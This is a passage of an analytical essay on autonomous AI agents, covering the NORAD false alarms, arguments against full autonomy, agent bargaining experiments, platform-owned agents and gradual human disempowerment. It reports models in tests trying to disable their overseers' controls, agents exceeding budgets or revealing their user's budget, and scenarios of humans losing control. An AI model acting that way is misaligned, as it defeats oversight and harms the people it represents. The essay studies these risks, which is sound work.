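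The paper seems to have merged two episodes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated at the time, attributes the November alarm to simulated data that had entered the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. It traces the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

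The sources disagree about which night the warning of 2,200 missiles came. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the displays in June showed 2 missiles and then 200. It dates the call in which an aide told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 were on their way to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates the same call to 3 June 1980, which is plausible because a chip that turned zeros into twos might produce the number 2,200. Reports about the bombers don't settle the date either, because Kimball has bomber forces on full alert in November, while Hart and Goldwater have crews starting their engines in June. The evidence shows only that the paper's date contradicts its own source.

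People caught the error on both occasions, so the date matters little to the argument, and how they caught it matters more. In June, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft shortly after the first warning. His standing instructions were to alert them at any indication of an attack, so at that point he did what a simple program would have done.

The command posts avoided anything worse because they had a second source of information, direct data from satellites and radar, which showed no missiles. The numbers also differed between command posts and didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would. Afterwards, the duty officer had new instructions to compare the two sources before alerting the crews in most conditions. The precedent therefore supports giving people independent evidence as well as the authority to say no. A user who can read only the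 agent's own account of its work has no such evidence.

The staff also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor signals or equipment changes from January 1979 to June 1980, plus 147 about possible threats. Even so, they found "an air of confusion" once the staff knew the data were wrong, and they wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the false alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

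It is also doubtful that the warning system was autonomous. Hart and Goldwater insisted that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to it. UPI reported, however, that the military's wider computer network could order preparations for war by itself, including putting bombers in the air. A computer could not launch a missile in either account. The episode is good evidence that a human check can work, but it doesn't show what happens when an autonomous system lacks one.

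### Agents that choose their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different definition of full autonomy. It uses a three-level scale from 1990, in which a system at the first level achieves objectives that somebody has set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no "responsible human oversight". By this standard, an agent that writes thousands of lines of code to fix a bug is not fully autonomous so long as somebody assigned it the bug.

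The paper gives twelve arguments against full autonomy. The first is that a system able to replace its assigned goal could choose one that threatens humanity's survival. Seven more concern what the paper calls misaligned values. AI systems can pick up deception and other human faults from their training data, reproduce social prejudice, evade control, and pursue their own goals in ways that harm other agents. They can also exploit flaws in how developers reward them, leave part of their reasoning out of their explanations, and face ethical dilemmas that people themselves disagree about. The other four arguments cover attacks such as poisoned training data, job losses, blind trust from users, and the rising number of new risks.

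The most relevant evidence Adewumi and colleagues cite is a set of tests by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models tried to disable their overseers' controls after testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. That looks more like pursuing an assigned goal too hard than inventing a new one, so it suggests that a system can be dangerous well below the third level. Adewumi and colleagues accept this for weapons, writing that a lethal autonomous weapon at the second level would be enough of an existential threat if it lacked responsible oversight. Oversight therefore matters more to their case than whether a system sets its own goals.

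Much of their other evidence has little to do with autonomy. Their list of fifteen cases includes a Microsoft chatbot's offensive tweets from 2016, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner and job cuts at technology companies. They also cite figures from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, climbed past 600. The figures count incidents reported in the media and don't separate autonomous systems from chatbots. The rise came shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, when far more people were using AI and far more journalists were writing about it.

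The paper answers six objections, some better than others. One objection is that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical, because on Kant's account autonomy means acting on universal moral principles. The paper replies that humans, whose agency AI imitates, have waged wars for generations. Another objection is that no AI could rationally change its final goal, to which the paper replies that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. It gives much the same reply to hopes for friendly AI, cooperative agents, or better safety procedures, which is that these may help but none guarantees safety. For instance, researchers have found that training a model to be helpful can partly conflict with training it to be harmless.

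The strongest practical objection is that people slow progress down. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people altogether would leave them redundant and take away their sense of being useful. This concern about human well-being would hold even if the machines never made a mistake. The researchers also decline to put a time limit on their position, because some of their arguments would still apply as the technology improved.

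They leave it to developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each use. This flexibility is understandable, since a surgical robot and a phone agent need different supervision. But a developer could look through an activity log once a week and call that responsible oversight. Without a minimum standard, almost any system could fall outside the definition.

### Advice or action

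The economist Daron Acemoglu objects to autonomous agents even when they work as intended. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), he sees a choice between AI that advises people and AI that acts for them. He thinks the first could improve human decisions, while the second could displace workers, increase inequality and undermine human agency.

Acemoglu's *Two models for agentic AI* (Oman Observer, 2025) argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, even when a machine supplies the information, and that they would lose much of this if they delegated everything. It adds that an industry focused on autonomous agents would probably automate more jobs. Acemoglu gives most weight to a third reason, about bargaining.

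Suppose one company sells a part to another. Both gain from a deal, but their interests conflict over the price. A buyer known never to compromise could force the price down, but few people negotiate this way because it gives them a bad reputation and most have neither the nerve nor the desire. A company could train an agent never to compromise. An AI that only gave advice might recommend the same tactic, but a person would then decide whether to use it.

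At first, only some companies would have such agents, and they would gain at the expense of the rest. Acemoglu expects that if everyone had one, negotiations would resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, the first to swerve loses, and both die if neither swerves. An agent trained to win will never swerve, so two such agents would crash.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose the part costs £60 to make and is worth £100 to the buyer, so a deal creates £40 for the buyer and seller to share.

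| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent is uncompromising |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is flexible** | £20 each | Buyer £5, seller £35 |
| **Buyer's agent is uncompromising** | Buyer £35, seller £5 | No deal, nothing for either |

A company would earn more with an uncompromising agent if nearly all others were flexible (about £35 per negotiation instead of £20), but if nearly all others were uncompromising, it would do better to accept £5 than to get nothing. The two styles pay equally well when the share of uncompromising agents, *p*, satisfies 35(1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.75. Each side then earns £8.75 on average, compared with £20 if everyone were flexible, and 56% of negotiations fail because both agents refuse to compromise.

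The danger is real in this simple model, though Acemoglu's version overstates it. If no agent ever gave way, the situation wouldn't last, because any owner could gain by retraining an agent to do so. People can also commit themselves without AI, as a shop does when it refuses to haggle, but an agent makes the commitment easy and believable. The argument also depends on owners wanting agents that won't give way, and the column has no evidence on how real agents bargain.

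The adviser model also has a weakness, because a manager who accepts every recommendation without checking it will bargain just as hard as the agent would have. Astrid's commentary *To work for us, AI must not think for us* describes later work by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on the effects of AI becoming very good at supplying the knowledge people need for a particular task. According to the commentary, handing over thinking in this way can have catastrophic results. If so, a very good adviser might also damage the learning that Acemoglu wants to protect. Acemoglu still wants developers to design agents to improve what people can do, and MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers* quotes him as calling the marketing of agents as replacements for humans "a losing proposition".

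### Code, sandboxes and a working stop

Programmers already use coding agents that routinely write and run new code, so Mitchell and colleagues would condemn a large class of existing products if they applied their scale strictly. But their paper's introduction defines fully autonomous agents as those that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and an agent that runs its code within limits set by a person may not fit that definition.

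Mitchell took up this distinction in the May 2025 interview, saying that fully autonomous agents themselves vary. Some write and run code inside a sandbox, a closed environment where the person deploying the agent decides which software and information it can reach. Others have no sandbox, and she called these the "highest risk" because people have removed every constraint on what the agent can do. Hugging Face, where she and her co-authors worked, provides sandboxes for agents, which suggests she did not think all code-writing agents were equally unacceptable.

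The narrower claim is easier to defend. It would allow a coding agent in a well-built sandbox but rule out one that runs on a programmer's own computer with access to all her files and passwords. Mitchell once lost three months of work when she ran a delete command one folder too high, and an agent can make the same mistake with a single line of code.

She doesn't think sandboxes are foolproof. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages that don't exist. Attackers have started to publish malicious packages under those names, so an agent that tries to use one may give the attackers access. The incidents of 2026 further test how well such barriers work.

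The definition could also depend on whether anyone can stop the agent, whatever kind of code it runs. Mitchell and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they call for reliable override systems and want people to be able to say "no" when an agent strays. But their argument would need some changes, because their table sorts agents by who writes the code and so provides no direct evidence about agents that nobody can stop. An agent that nobody can stop might never hurt anyone if it has only three harmless functions, and a closely supervised agent that writes code could still do serious damage before its supervisor reacted.

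This definition would also change what a ban could cover, because whether a stop works depends on where and how people use the agent. The same program may have a working stop in a laboratory and none in a customer's office. It would therefore be hard to tell which programs a rule against *developing* such agents covers. A rule about use is easier to defend: nobody should run an agent that can do serious harm unless a person can stop it in time. This claim is more modest than the title of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and their reasoning supports it better.

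A rule against building fully autonomous agents would exclude some systems that people want. Mitchell acknowledges that military decisions sometimes have to be made within milliseconds, too fast for a human to stop them, but she worries about harm from systems whose decisions nobody can reliably predict. Adewumi and colleagues discuss a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that its proponent doesn't explain whose laws these would be or how anyone could verify that the weapons obeyed them.

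A similar dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most of what people can. Its supporters hope it could help with climate change and hunger, and some expect it to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds AGI, humans should always keep some control over it. Mitchell later explained that this would be difficult because AGI is supposed to find solutions people haven't thought of, whereas making an agent safe requires people to anticipate what it might do.

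She also told the Institute for Security and Technology that she expects companies to build and deploy fully autonomous agents without any human constraints, whatever she recommends. She used to assume the market would prevent this, because customers wouldn't want faulty systems running untrusted code, but some organisations went ahead without customer demand. She therefore wants researchers to develop safety guarantees that outsiders can verify, much as differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about personal data. She favours open code that independent auditors can test, and models trained for a single task, which would learn too little about other domains to act in them.

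## The case for letting agents act, and who gains when they bargain

Much of the case for autonomous agents is about customers who have to bargain with more experienced companies. A phone company negotiates contracts all day, while a mother who wants a cheaper one does it perhaps every two years, after work, with someone who knows every tariff and how much discount to offer. Often she will sensibly give up and pay. People who favour agents think software can change this.

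### Time, knowledge and persistence

*Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on agents as participants in markets, notes that software agents can respond in milliseconds, work without sleep and conduct many negotiations at once. The mother's agent could ask twenty companies for quotes overnight, then go back to each with the best offer from the rest.

An agent could also draw on what other customers have learned. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a market in which people inspect products for fit and later customers learn from the results. Easier and more informative search helps people avoid poor matches. If one family's agent discovers a hidden roaming charge, the next family may avoid it. But the model's results apply to any search technology with the same information structure, not just AI, so agents would have to do this better than price-comparison websites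 already do to offer an advantage.

On this view, people who have nobody to ask for advice have the most to gain from agents. A rich family can call an accountant or a lawyer. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than most households could save on a phone bill, but an agent makes it worth haggling over such small sums.

Agents help whoever currently leaves deals unnegotiated, which complicates the argument because that includes some very large businesses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms have many suppliers they cannot afford to negotiate with one by one, and that agents could extend bargaining to all of them. Any systematic error would also spread across all those deals.

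Competition is another argument for letting agents act. If one wholesaler's agents renegotiate a thousand supply contracts overnight, a rival whose managers must sign each one will probably pay more for its stock. States face similar pressure in defence, where Mitchell accepts that some decisions come too fast for a person to stop. This pressure is a good reason to expect firms and states to delegate but a weaker reason to welcome it, because if all the rivals delegate, they may end up no better off than before, or worse off if Acemoglu is right about agents that never compromise.

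### The cost of asking permission

Supporters of autonomy also argue that requiring a person to approve every step removes much of the benefit. An agent that needs the mother's consent for each message can bargain only while she is awake and looking at her phone.

In the experiment described in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people traded chips in a bargaining game with access to an AI that could act as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. People could change the AI's proposals when it acted as an adviser or a coach. The baseline came from an earlier study by Qian and colleagues, in which 72 people playing without AI scored 0.537 on a scaled measure of their group's gains. Those players traded cautiously and often swapped chips one for one because it seemed fair, which limited what the group could earn. *Choose Your Agent* examines how much of what it calls a "Delegate advantage" comes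 from people filtering the AI's proposals in the other two modes.

Even if filtering explains all of it, the people may not have been making mistakes. Someone might prefer an even swap to a more profitable one that feels like taking advantage, and a score based on profit counts that preference as a loss. The argument also works better against some kinds of approval than others. Approving forty messages to a phone company would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but it takes only a few minutes to read a two-year contract before the agent signs it.

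### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

Hooker and Kim (2019) go much further in their philosophical defence of autonomy, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They argue that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence. A merely independent machine finds its own way to a goal, so a caregiving robot might microwave its owner's cat for dinner. Hooker and Kim instead use autonomy in the Kantian sense of acting on reasons, and conclude that a machine that is autonomous in this sense could not be unethical.

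The argument starts from what makes something an action. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, but when a person holds her breath to stop hiccups, her reason also explains what she does. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and only coherent reasons can do so. Ethical principles, on this view, are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so unethical behaviour is not autonomous action.

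The claim about ethical principles needs the most defence. Hooker and Kim hold that if a reason justifies something for one person, it justifies it for anyone with the same reason. Someone who lies for convenience is therefore endorsing a policy of everyone doing so, but under that policy nobody would believe the lies and they would stop working. The test doesn't forbid every lie. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, to avoid revealing anything. They would still achieve that if everyone in their position lied and the police stopped believing them.

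In a similar argument, each agent must respect the autonomy of others. Hooker (2018, preprint) concludes that autonomous machines would not take over and oppress people, and that a faulty robot would agree to let its owner switch it off for repair.

Hooker and Kim's reasoning is ingenious, but their conclusion is largely true by definition. When a machine hurts someone, they can say that it wasn't autonomous, but that doesn't help the person it hurt. Adewumi and colleagues object that humans have long waged wars. This doesn't quite answer Hooker and Kim, who could say that people who start unjust wars aren't autonomous either.

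It is also hard to tell whether a machine passes the test. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance programmed to use its siren on non-emergency trips, with a separate rule for each route and time of day. Each rule is so narrow that other drivers would hardly notice if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for all the rules is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would start to ignore sirens. An inspector therefore has to know the machine's real reason, but Hooker and Kim say that a neural network's output is a cause of behaviour, not a reason for it.

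By their standard, today's agents are independent but not autonomous, so the argument supports caution about them. The article says that nothing in it implies autonomous machines can or should be built. Hooker compares building one to raising a child, since some will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

It is easier to test whether agents get good deals for the people they represent. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then spent a week posting advertisements, haggling and closing deals without consulting anyone.

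Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals in only one of the all-Opus versions, and they didn't know which one it was until the end.

In that version the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

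The better model, Opus, gave its users a clear advantage. They completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (about 13% of the average price of $20.05), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (about 12%). The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, so the same-item differences are more reliable. Even those may be too large if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities.

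Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they started with higher asking prices. This suggests that tough instructions can't make up for a weak model. However, Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and how they prompted their agents did affect the results. If that finding is right, people who are good at giving instructions also have an advantage.

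Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. On a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The preference for Opus could reflect slight awareness, but 28 people are too few to tell. These people could also compare the results of all four markets side by side, and a customer with one agent and one price would find it much harder to notice a disadvantage.

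Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the better one pays for itself. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment gives some evidence about inequality between individuals, but nobody in it bargained against a company.

### When the seller has the better agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market closer to ordinary shopping. Nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and two each from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, took turns as buyer and seller of real products such as electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers used 50 products and five budgets, and stopped each negotiation after 30 rounds.

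To measure the disadvantage of having a weak agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing of agents reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with the equal match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | 2.09% higher |
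| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | 2.09% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | 1.10% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | 14.13% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | 7.62% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | 6.94% lower |

Weak sellers seem to lose far more than weak buyers. Their losses are larger than the last column shows, because it measures the price and their costs stay the same. If a product costs the seller £80 and normally sells for £100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit from £20 to £6.

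Weak buyers probably lost little because both sides knew the retail price. Two strong agents settled on a discount of about 6%, so a buyer that won no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more than a strong one. Listed prices protect people who are bad at haggling. If companies stopped listing prices because agents could negotiate every sale, weak buyers might lose much more than 2%.

Households also mostly buy, while companies mostly sell, and in this experiment the seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. In Anthropic's market, where second-hand goods had no official price, a good model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

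No people took part in the simulation, so nobody could notice a loss. In real life, a 2% loss would be easy to miss. On a £30 monthly phone bill it is 60p, but a company that collected it from a million customers would make £7.2 million a year.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget almost 12% of the time, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. Several models told the seller their budget when asked, then accepted a price above retail. The results for people with little money are mixed. Agents with small budgets bargained harder and won larger discounts, but they were also the ones that overspent. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but people with better models would still have an advantage.

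### Too many offers

Shopping also involves finding a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor, question the businesses' agents and place an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and some smaller open ones.

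Customers wanted particular items along with features such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worthless. The researchers calculated each customer's gain as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of getting what the customer asked for, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that usually costs $20, a customer who finds a suitable one for $18 gains $22, and a customer who pays $18 at a restaurant with no outdoor seating loses $18.

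When the market gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. When agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than picking at random from the businesses with the right items, or picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the features. Neither method represents how real shoppers choose, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would do better than a person who spent ten minutes calling businesses.

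The agents got worse results for their customers when they had more choice. When they saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

All of them also tended to accept the first proposal, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a good offer. This undermines the argument from persistence, because although an agent could collect twenty quotes overnight, these agents often took the first one that arrived. The tendency also gives businesses a reason to invest in faster replies instead of lower prices.

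An AI agent can look successful because it is willing to settle. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, summarises supply-chain experiments in which AI agents reached a deal more often than humans did. According to the review, this could make supply chains more efficient and also more unequal. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model also closed more sales than average, but at thin margins.

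### Who owns the agent

In all three experiments, each agent had instructions to serve one side only. An ordinary customer's agent may not serve the customer alone. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Muse, a free app from Meta that can negotiate deals, make purchases and phone companies for its user. According to the article, households and firms will compete over who keeps the savings. A company that gives away an agent has to earn money from it, and it could do so by charging businesses for access to the agent's users.

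Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, classify go-betweens by whether they represent one side, whose interests they serve, and how much they shape the relationship between the two sides. A good lawyer represents a single client, while an online platform deals with both sides, serves its own interests and controls what each side can do. eBay, for example, stops its users from exchanging contact details.

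A "platform agent" would bring these habits to everything its user does online. It could favour the platform's own products or those of its advertisers. It would also know the mother far better than a website does, so it could tailor its persuasion to her, and after several years she would be reluctant to start again with a rival. In the terms of Lazar's earlier work, Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to increase the degree, scope and concentration of platforms' power.

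They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users. An advocate might run on the mother's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could block tracking, gather posts from several social networks in one place and make switching providers easier. Buyers and sellers could then deal with each other through their own advocates and depend less on the platform.

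Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will prevail unless somebody intervenes, because platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. They propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking outside agents and make sure users could take their data elsewhere. Agents would carry credentials identifying someone accountable for them, and independent clearing houses would monitor their transactions for fraud and collusion.

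There are good objections, several of them from the paper itself. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that builds advocates needs revenue and may later change sides. Users may prefer the platform's agent because it is convenient, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents have better prospects because they can work across existing networks without waiting for everyone to leave, so one small company could start alone. This is plausible only if the platforms can't shut out the company's agents, and the researchers expect the platforms to try. Much therefore depends on competition law, and the researchers admit that the United States has no history of successful major antitrust action against platforms.

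Even a perfectly loyal agent may lose to the phone company's agent if it runs on a cheap model. One remedy in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) is for users to tell their agents to deal only with others of the same capability. That could work for two people trading a bike, but a phone company can choose its own agent and tell customers to accept it or go elsewhere. The paper also mentions baseline services, and doubts that the problem has an easy solution. It still argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users, even if they create new inequalities.

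A seller's agent isn't necessarily bad for buyers either. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study in which sellers' AI shopping assistants increased sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that more customers got something that suited them.

### Measuring the gap

A household can gain from an agent and still fall further behind the company it deals with. Suppose a phone plan is worth £40 a month to the household, costs the company £20 to provide and sells for £32.

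| | Worth to the family | Price | Cost to the company | Family's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | £40 | £32 | £20 | £8 | £12 |
| Family's agent wins a lower price | £40 | £28 | £20 | £12 | £8 |
| Family's agent finds a better plan | £46 | £37 | £20 | £9 | £17 |
| Company's agent is stronger | £40 | £36 | £20 | £4 | £16 |

The better plan leaves the family £1 better off, but the company's lead grows from £4 to £8. Bansal and colleagues' measure of consumer welfare would count this as a success, but a measure based on price alone, such as Zhu and colleagues' discount rate, would count it as a worse deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* usefully distinguishes between creating value, transferring it to the other side and destroying it through delay or bad deals. Researchers must record what both sides gain to know which has happened.

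A convincing test would randomly assign real households an independent agent, a platform's agent or no agent, let companies use their own agents, and follow both sides for at least a year. It would subtract fees and the cost of mistakes from any gains. Agents would be narrowing the gap between households and companies if households kept a larger share of the total gain, including households that could afford only a cheap agent. They would be widening it if companies' share grew, or if only households with expensive agents kept up. Comparing the independent and platform agents would show how much it matters who owns the agent.

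The researchers would also need to check what happens to people without agents, since a company might charge them more to fund discounts to agents. And they should ask each household how well it thinks it did before showing it any comparison. People who can't tell that their agent is losing have no reason to replace it, so competition between agents would do little for them.

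## The case that control is lost through many small delegations

People could lose power by living in a society that runs on AI agents, even if their own agents are loyal, obedient and good at bargaining. The mother's agent may get her a cheaper phone contract while her employer stops needing her work and her government stops needing her taxes. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this loss could become permanent. Their paper first circulated in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

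Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay, fight and take part.
2. AI can increasingly do these things, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition punishes a company or state that keeps people in the work anyway.
4. People who lose influence over the economy, culture or the state tend to lose it over the other two as well.

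If all four hold, people could become unable to steer society even though every agent did what it was told. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper and quoted its claim that the danger exists "without any coordinated power-seeking".

### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because an institution that can't function without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens in work. A general who gives a monstrous order has to worry that the soldiers will refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons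 could leave room for such disobedience.

The same reasoning applies to culture. In the past, cultures could evolve only in directions that kept people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI makes human labour obsolete, that constraint disappears. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this argument one of the paper's great points.

Being needed seems to protect people, but it isn't their only protection. Retired people supply little labour, yet many rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A government funded by oil can more easily ignore its taxpayers, and several do, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Explicit controls, such as voting, may therefore survive the loss of implicit ones, such as the need for people's labour and taxes, if they are strong enough beforehand.

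Earlier technologies are evidence against the second premise, because they mostly raised living standards without leaving people powerless. Tractors eliminated most farm work, but factories and offices then needed the people who would have done it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace human thinking as well as labour across most of what society does, so people might have no other role to move into. Past cases can't settle whether that will happen, because employers in all of them still needed people somewhere.

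*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the change may take a while. It predicts that people will compete with other people who work in teams with AI before they compete directly with autonomous agents. Employers in that period would still need people, though perhaps fewer of them.

### The cost of holding back

Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its manufacturing. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong reason to stop intervening. People could lose control without anyone wanting that to happen, because each decision to delegate can make sense on its own.

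One objection is that competition might favour companies that keep people in control, because customers trust them and they make fewer expensive mistakes. This is partly true, but the saving from avoided mistakes shrinks as agents improve. Suppose a human review of a supply contract costs £40 and catches every serious error, and an error costs the firm £10,000. If the agent makes a serious error in one contract out of 200, the review saves £50 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better agent errs in one out of 500, the review saves only £20, and a rival with no reviewers has lower costs.

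Competition gives firms a reason to keep humans in control only while that control pays for itself. Firms also leave third parties out of this calculation, though third parties might want human review even when the firm doesn't.

A rule that binds every competitor lets each one keep people in control without falling behind. Aviation authorities require two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline can undercut the others by flying without pilots. Rival states find it much harder to agree on such rules. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, national security officials may think it irresponsible not to adopt a superior system, and operations may then become too complex for anyone to oversee. The paper does offer one reason for rivals to accept limits. A government that distrusts the enemy's officers may still prefer them to a fully autonomous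 system that pursues military objectives without compassion.

### How one loss leads to another

The fourth premise turns separate problems into a threat to humanity as a whole. If people earn less, they have less money for journalism, art and political campaigns. AI systems might fill the gap, and what they produce could make further delegation seem normal. Voters who see it as normal may elect governments that delegate more, and those governments may do less to protect people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues add that where an institution already rewards something people don't want, AI may pursue it more aggressively. A phone company that profits from confusing tariffs could have an agent design thousands of them.

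The most detailed published reply is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with looking at society as well as technology, but objects that all the feedback in their scenario makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He argues that real people notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means and organise. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

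Jedlička thinks beliefs about AI could matter as much as AI itself. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, people who expect AI to take over their work or their government may act long before it can. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development. It might lead to a reversal, violent conflict, or countries going in different directions.

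A good objection to the idea of a smooth, quiet decline in human control is that feedback can also help people keep control. Voters who still control their government can tax AI companies, and people who receive that money can pay for media that represent them. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why the harmful feedback would be stronger.

A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the company needs the customers. If institutions stopped needing people, as the first premise holds, resistance would lose much of its force just when people had the most cause for it. Jedlička shows that people will probably resist, but not that they will win. His argument is most reassuring if they resist early, while institutions still need them.

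### Counting who decides

These arguments would be easier to test if somebody could measure how much control people have lost. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

The model represents a decision as a group's choice among alternatives and describes which coalitions within the group can settle it. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the group chooses *x* over *y* whenever all the coalition's members prefer *x* to *y*, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Coalitions can include AI systems as well as people. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions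 are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

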